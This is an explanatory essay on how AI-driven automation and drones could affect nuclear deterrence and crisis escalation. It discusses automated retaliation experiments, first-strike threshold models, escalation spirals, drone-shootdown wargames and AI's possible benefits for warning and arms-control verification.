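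The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up the ability to back down. If its conditions are met, the computer launches even if the result is disastrous, unless its programmers have programmed it to take the consequences into account.

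The argument depends on the opponent giving way. Suppose that a leader gains 10 points if the opponent backs down and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that any launch leads to such a war. If r is the chance that the opponent crosses the line anyway, the expected value of an automatic threat that nobody can stop is:

(1 − r) × 10 − r × 1,000

With these invented numbers, the threat is worth making only if r is below about 1%. A leader who keeps control can bluff and lose only some reputation if the bluff fails, so the leader has a strong reason to build in a secret override. But an opponent who suspects an override has little more reason to believe the threat than before.

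Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" partly avoids this problem. He imagined two climbers tied together, one of whom moves closer to the edge to frighten the other. The climber does not have to jump, because the risk of slipping is enough. An automatic system could create a similar risk without making war certain, but nobody knows how to build a nuclear command system with a chosen, small probability of disaster.

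### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

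In the first study, about half the participants read each version. The second study used the same method but removed the statements that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In the third study, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
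| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
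| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of other participants. Still, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing it. That is far above the 1% chance of resistance at which the automatic threat stopped being worthwhile in the calculation above, although survey support is not the same as the chance that a government would resist.

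The MPs' answers are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to cross the line but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters when a machine was involved. The nine-point effect is also modest. It amounts to a net change of about ten MPs, so a second group of politicians might give a noticeably different result.

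Making the threat explicit also made it more credible. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that after reading a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, 35% of participants in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56% thought so. A leader could therefore gain some credibility just by speaking plainly, without giving a computer any control.

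### Error, hacking and imitation

The automatic system in the experiments would be much easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter. Perimeter, as Blair describes it, needed an activation message, nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff. The meteor that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, with the energy of about 440 kilotons of TNT, would not have met those conditions. It produced a flash, a blast wave and a ground tremor, but no radioactivity, and Moscow did not lose contact with its forces. The system in the experiments needs only a report of a NATO missile or strike aircraft. During a war in Estonia, many aircraft would be flying near the border, and a misread radar track could start a nuclear attack.

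Keeping an automatic system switched off until a crisis reduces the risk, but officials have to recognise a crisis correctly. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who took part in Korobushin's interview, said that his department had treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period". At the time, the Soviet Union was also using a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, which contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. Leaders who relied on such a program might have activated Perimeter because of their own bias.

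An opponent could also disable the system and then strike without fear of automatic retaliation, while a third party who fed it false data might start a war between two rivals. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not be enough to protect it, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment on a disconnected network. In a series of war games summarized by Schwartz and Horowitz, many of the officers, officials and academics who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Announcing an automatic system could therefore encourage the kind of attack it was meant to deter.

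A country that automates retaliation would lose much of the advantage if its rival did the same, just as neither driver in a game of chicken can avoid the crash if both throw out their steering wheels. Two automatic systems could also react to each other faster than people could intervene, as trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "dead hand" because newer weapons leave too little time to respond. Their case is weak as long as American missile submarines can retaliate after an attack. ChinaTalk likewise presents an automated chain of command as something Russia needs but the United States does not.

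Few countries have imitated Russia's nuclear drones. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States tested reactors for a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the early 1960s and cancelled the project in 1964, although Putin likes to call Burevestnik and Poseidon unique. North Korea has imitated Poseidon, at least in its publicity. Its claim that the Haeil drone could cause a radioactive tsunami closely resembles the claims about Poseidon.

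### From survey answers to leaders' decisions

The experiments measure how people might react to an automatic threat, not whether a leader would make one. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order was real. A real opponent would have to judge for itself whether the order was real, and inspectors cannot prove that a computer has sole control, just as they cannot prove that a human does. A public test of the system might persuade the opponent, but it would also help the opponent find weaknesses.

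The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair's account of it appeared almost two years after the country dissolved. The system may have improved the Soviet ability to retaliate, but it could not have deterred American leaders who did not know about it.

Leaders also have personal reasons to keep control. Kristensen and colleagues report that a launch order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, so he apparently cannot launch alone. Automatic retaliation would bypass all three. Russia has not joined the Western pledge on human control, which leaves it freer to automate, but in its many nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine it has not claimed that a computer would carry them out.

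The strategist Herman Kahn, who popularised the idea of a doomsday machine, rejected it because people could not control it well enough. In a passage reproduced by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that if deterrence broke down, "a failure kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Akhromeev may have reached a similar view. If Surikov's account is correct, Akhromeev turned down a design for an automatic trigger that both the head of the missile institute and the party secretary for military industry had approved.

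## How these tools could turn a crisis into nuclear war

A crisis could end in nuclear war, even without an automatic trigger, if leaders on each side feared that the other was about to strike. AI and drones could increase that fear by making weapons easier to find, shortening the time to decide or making a conventional attack look like a nuclear one. They could also reduce it. Experiments have tested how people react to the loss of a drone. But nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which AI played a large part, so most of the other arguments rest on reasoning and on incidents in conventional wars.

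### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that fear makes the other more likely to shoot.

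A simplified model of one leader's choice shows how much depends on what a first strike could achieve. Suppose the leader can either strike first or wait. Striking first brings a loss of F, because some of the opponent's weapons survive and retaliate. Waiting brings a loss of S if the opponent attacks and no loss if it does not. If p is the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack, the expected loss from waiting is p × S. Striking first therefore looks better when:

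p > F ÷ S

With losses of 80 for striking first and 100 for being struck first, the leader would strike first only if they thought an attack was more than 80% likely. If better targeting let a first strike destroy more of the opponent's weapons and cut the loss from striking first to 40, the threshold would fall to 40%. A leader who put the chance of attack at 50% would have waited before the improvement but would now strike, although the opponent's intentions have not changed. The opponent can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to consider striking first.

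If striking first would save nothing, F equals S, and even near-certainty of an enemy attack would not justify a first strike. F stays close to S when the opponent's forces can survive a first strike. SIPRI (2025) expects the large and varied arsenals of technologically advanced states to remain fairly secure in the near term, but sees more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. A fall from 80 to 40 is therefore more plausible for a country facing a few dozen mobile launchers than for one facing a submarine fleet that drones would struggle to find in the open ocean.

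The model leaves out a great deal:

- The leader has only two choices, although a real one could also negotiate, disperse forces or launch on warning.
- Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, although a leader who is losing a conventional war may not see it that way.
- The opponent's dead do not count, and neither do moral objections to killing them.
- A loss of 40 may be the average of a strike that goes well and costs 10 and one that goes badly and costs 70. Many leaders would refuse that gamble.
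- The leader decides once, although someone who waits today can usually decide again tomorrow.

Most of these omissions make a first strike look more attractive than it would be. The model can show whether better targeting makes a frightened leader more or less likely to attack, but it cannot predict when one would.

Fear of future weakness could create a similar pressure earlier. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. If governments believed that the winner could dominate everyone else, they would have a reason to go to war before a rival built it. This argument depends on what governments believe, so it could apply even if the winner's advantage turned out to be small.

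### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could build on each other. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the idea, describes Schelling's first attempt, a game in which each side had some known chance of attacking against its own better judgement. The game did not produce a spiral. If both chances were low enough, neither side chose to attack, and if either was too high, both did.

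He then built a model around warning systems. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger retaliation. When one side becomes more worried, it makes its system more sensitive. This raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so the other side makes its own system more sensitive too.

Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose side A's chance of attacking by mistake rises by a points for every one-point rise in side B's, and B's rises by b points for every one-point rise in A's. If an incident raises A's chance by one point, B's reaction and A's response to it add another a × b points. The next round adds (a × b)², and so on. The total rise in A's chance is:

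1 ÷ (1 − a × b)

If both sides react with a strength of 0.5, the one-point rise grows to about 1.3 points and stops. At a strength of 0.9, it grows to about 5.3 points. If the two strengths multiplied together (a × b) equal 1 or more, the rise keeps growing without limit.

AI could raise or lower these numbers. Better filters might let a worried government make its warning system more sensitive without causing as many false alarms, which would weaken the reaction. Software that raised the alert level automatically would probably strengthen the reaction.

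The warning model explains how a spiral could happen, but it is not evidence that one would. Nobody has measured how strong these reactions are in real governments. Each side in the model treats the other's chance of attack as fixed and never foresees its reaction, whereas real leaders can anticipate each other and talk. Wilson also shows that Schelling borrowed the mathematics from models of national income, which he had studied as a young economist.

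### Less time to decide

AI could shorten the hours or days before a launch, when leaders have the most choice, though it cannot shorten the half hour that an ICBM takes to arrive. Suppose a country needs two hours to move its mobile missiles out of their bases, and its opponent needs six hours to turn a satellite photograph into an air strike. The country can watch for four hours before deciding whether to disperse the missiles. If AI cuts the opponent's time to three hours, the country can watch for only one. Dispersing early protects the missiles, but it may look like preparation for an attack.

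How dangerous this would be depends on the country. SIPRI notes that the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a mistake could have immediate consequences. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. India and China have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads away from launchers in peacetime, although China seems to be moving towards launch on warning. SIPRI also suggests requiring several people to authorise nuclear use at critical points, which would catch some errors but use up some of the remaining time.

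A government that feared it could not decide in time might hand the decision to a machine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite recent promises to keep humans in control. It accepts that machines might decide more rationally, but a rational choice based on a false warning would still be a disaster.

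There is good evidence that people make serious mistakes under short deadlines, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. AI has also sped up conventional targeting; Maven cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. It is an inference that AI would bring the same speed to a nuclear crisis.

Crisis games with language models add little evidence about this risk. In Payne's scenario about fear of a first strike, the instructions made p and S in the threshold model very high, so striking first was bound to look attractive.

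### Attacks on shared networks

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect conventional as well as nuclear missiles, and help direct defences against them. An enemy might attack a satellite to win a conventional battle, but the United States might fear that the attack was meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. Strategists call the result inadvertent escalation, because the attacker did not expect to cross the other side's nuclear threshold.

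Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warned that conventional weapons increasingly threaten such shared systems, even those far from the fighting. A government might misread an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war. It might also fear losing its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because it needs the same sensors to intercept missiles or strike the enemy's launchers. Acton calls these dangers "misinterpreted warning" and the "damage-limitation window".

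Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why the risk is growing between the United States and both Russia and China. Conventional and cyber weapons are getting better at attacking command systems. The American nuclear system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, rely more on equipment that conventional forces also use. The United States has cut costs by keeping fewer backups. All three countries also have military plans that include attacks on an opponent's command networks.

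New weapons can create entanglement where little existed before. Acton gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide at very high speed. Ground radars designed for ballistic missiles would mostly fail to detect them, but early-warning satellites could detect them. If the United States deployed such weapons with conventional warheads, Russia's satellites would help defend against them, which would give American commanders a new reason to attack those satellites.

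AI could add to the problem in two ways. SIPRI warns that it could make an attack on a shared system, such as a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite network, seem more likely to succeed. The data platforms that AI depends on could also become shared targets. If one platform prepared both conventional target lists and reports for nuclear staff, an enemy who disabled it to stop air strikes would also leave the nuclear staff with less information.

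The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes the danger, pointing out that countries have struck systems able to carry nuclear weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement may even deter attacks by making them too risky. Recent wars support the first point. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Daryl Kimball writes in Arms Control Today that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons.

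These cases show that such attacks do not usually lead to nuclear war, but not that the risk is small. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten in a row would not lead to it. The attacks also had some effect on policy. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, which SIPRI links to Russia's concern about drone incursions during the war.

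Governments could reduce the danger without an agreement. Acton's simplest proposal is to teach military planners that an attack on a shared network may have a purely conventional aim, and that the other side may see a nuclear aim in their own attacks. He also suggests banning tests of anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, since the most important shared satellites are in high orbits.

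### Two automated systems reacting to each other

In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how the American and Soviet alert systems could start a war. He had read a news report that American bombers had taken off several times because radar operators mistook meteors and other objects for an attack. If Soviet bombers took off in response, he said, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other had attacked.

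Software could produce a similar exchange much faster, even if each program worked as designed. Suppose a country's surveillance program detects unusual radar activity across the border and sends drones closer to investigate. The neighbour's air-defence program classifies the drones as a threat and turns on more radars. The surveillance program then reports that radar activity is increasing, without accounting for its own role in the increase.

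*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could come from automated systems, human decisions, missing information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start a war. Shanahan adds that an opponent could introduce false information, such as a fabricated recording of a leader announcing an attack. He also warns that merely believing a rival has automated its nuclear command could be destabilising.

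Human approval can slow such a spiral even if only one side requires it. In Schelling's warning model, two systems that each react with a strength of 0.9 turn a one-point rise into 5.3 points. If officers on one side reject half of their system's proposed reactions, that side's strength falls to 0.45 and the total rise to about 1.7 points. If they approve every proposal, the total rise remains 5.3 points.

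The closest real example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped to stop the fall, which gives some support to Kimball's proposed firebreaks between AI systems and nuclear escalation. However, no authority can impose a pause on two hostile armed forces as an exchange can on all its traders. There is no publicly known case of two military AI systems driving each other towards war, so the argument for this path rests almost entirely on reasoning and comparison with markets.

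### Whether drones calm or inflame a crisis

Drones could make crises more common, because a government can send one without risking a pilot. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force. But a government that loses a drone may also have less reason to retaliate than if it had lost a pilot.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the second idea with seven teams made up of 28 people with military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

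| | Drone shot down | Crewed aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. But they joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that chose strikes tried to limit casualties.

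Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three with a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot survived.

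The games had important limits. All the players worked from an American point of view, nobody played Katunia, and the crisis had no nuclear element. The Predator was a fairly cheap drone that some players considered disposable. Players might have reacted differently to losing a drone that was guarding a missile submarine.

Real incidents mostly fit the results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But deaths do not always lead to strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States assembled a large force but did not attack.

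On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million. The World (2022), an American radio programme, credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. But he also said he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing how many people they would probably kill. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The incident is good evidence that the lack of a crew encouraged restraint, but it also shows that losing a drone can bring two countries close to open fighting.

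China's seizure of an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 was much less dangerous. The United States protested, and China returned the drone within days. Nobody was hurt, and the drone was a fairly cheap glider for measuring ocean conditions. China would probably have been more cautious about seizing a boat with Americans on board, so the case suggests that using drones can invite interference but also limit the response to it.

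Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in another wargame, in which players were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he expects drones to bring more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether that is safer overall depends on how many more incidents occur and how much less likely each one is to start a war. If crewed patrols led to two shootdowns in ten years, each with a 10% chance of starting a war, and drone patrols led to 20, each with a 1% chance, the expected number of wars would be 0.2 in both cases.

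This evidence concerns attacks on drones. Attacks by drones on nuclear forces differ because the victim loses bombers or radars and perhaps people. A drone that follows a missile submarine is also dangerous, mainly because of what it reports. Its advantage over a crewed submarine doing the same job is that the other navy could destroy it without killing anyone.

### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

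Shanahan writes that the possible benefits of AI include better warning, better tracking of an opponent's forces, stronger verification of arms control and safer warheads. He thinks the harm from faster nuclear decisions and less human involvement would probably outweigh these benefits. But a government could adopt better warning or verification without speeding up its decisions or removing people from them.

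**Better warning** could stop a frightened leader from crossing the threshold for a first strike. Suppose an ambiguous signal makes the leader think there is a 50% chance of attack, which is above the 40% threshold in the earlier example. An independent sensor that would detect 90% of real attacks, and almost never gives a false alarm, finds nothing. The estimated chance of attack then falls to about 9%:

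(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Machine learning could help here by making each sensor miss fewer attacks, so leaders could be more confident that there is no attack when a sensor detects nothing. The Space Force's trial on missile tracks is evidence that software can remove false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that leaders would be calmer in a crisis. The benefit also depends on keeping the sensors independent.

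Drones can also warn of a conventional attack. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal called "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch an opponent's forces so closely that it cannot prepare an attack in secret. A defender who sees the preparations can reinforce the border in time, and the opponent may give up the plan. Preventing the conventional war would also prevent any nuclear crisis it might lead to. The argument is reasonable, but constant surveillance of mobile nuclear missiles could make a nuclear crisis more likely.

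**Better verification** could reduce fears about what a rival is building. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty against nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The organisation combines data on ground vibrations, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the sea and traces of radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is using AI for remote monitoring and inspections. Software can flag unusual events in surveillance video, and drones can enter places that are dangerous for inspectors.

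There is better evidence that AI helps with verification in practice than there is for most of its other benefits, but AI also helps people hide weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog think inspectors currently have the advantage, but warn that inspectors could lose it because commercial AI improves quickly while governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis. Their simulations use invented starting values to compare possible futures, so they do not show when concealment would overtake detection.

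A satellite that counts mobile missiles for a treaty could also help to target them. Countries could reduce this risk by sharing images only after a delay. Inspectors can check a limit on launchers with photographs that are weeks old, but an attacker needs to know where the launchers are now.

**More secure communications** would make it harder to paralyse a country's nuclear forces by attacking its command system. An attacker would expect more retaliation, so its loss from striking first might rise from 40 back to 80, and its threshold from 40% to 80%. Leaders who trusted their communications would also have less reason to launch early or to authorise subordinates in advance to fire. AI can help by spotting network intruders, and relay drones could provide another route for orders.

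STRATCOM uses AI in network defence, but nobody has published results showing that this makes nuclear orders more likely to get through. SIPRI notes that attackers can corrupt or disable AI systems, so a defensive program could become a weak point. Such a program would be safest as an addition to simple backup links that keep working when the software fails.
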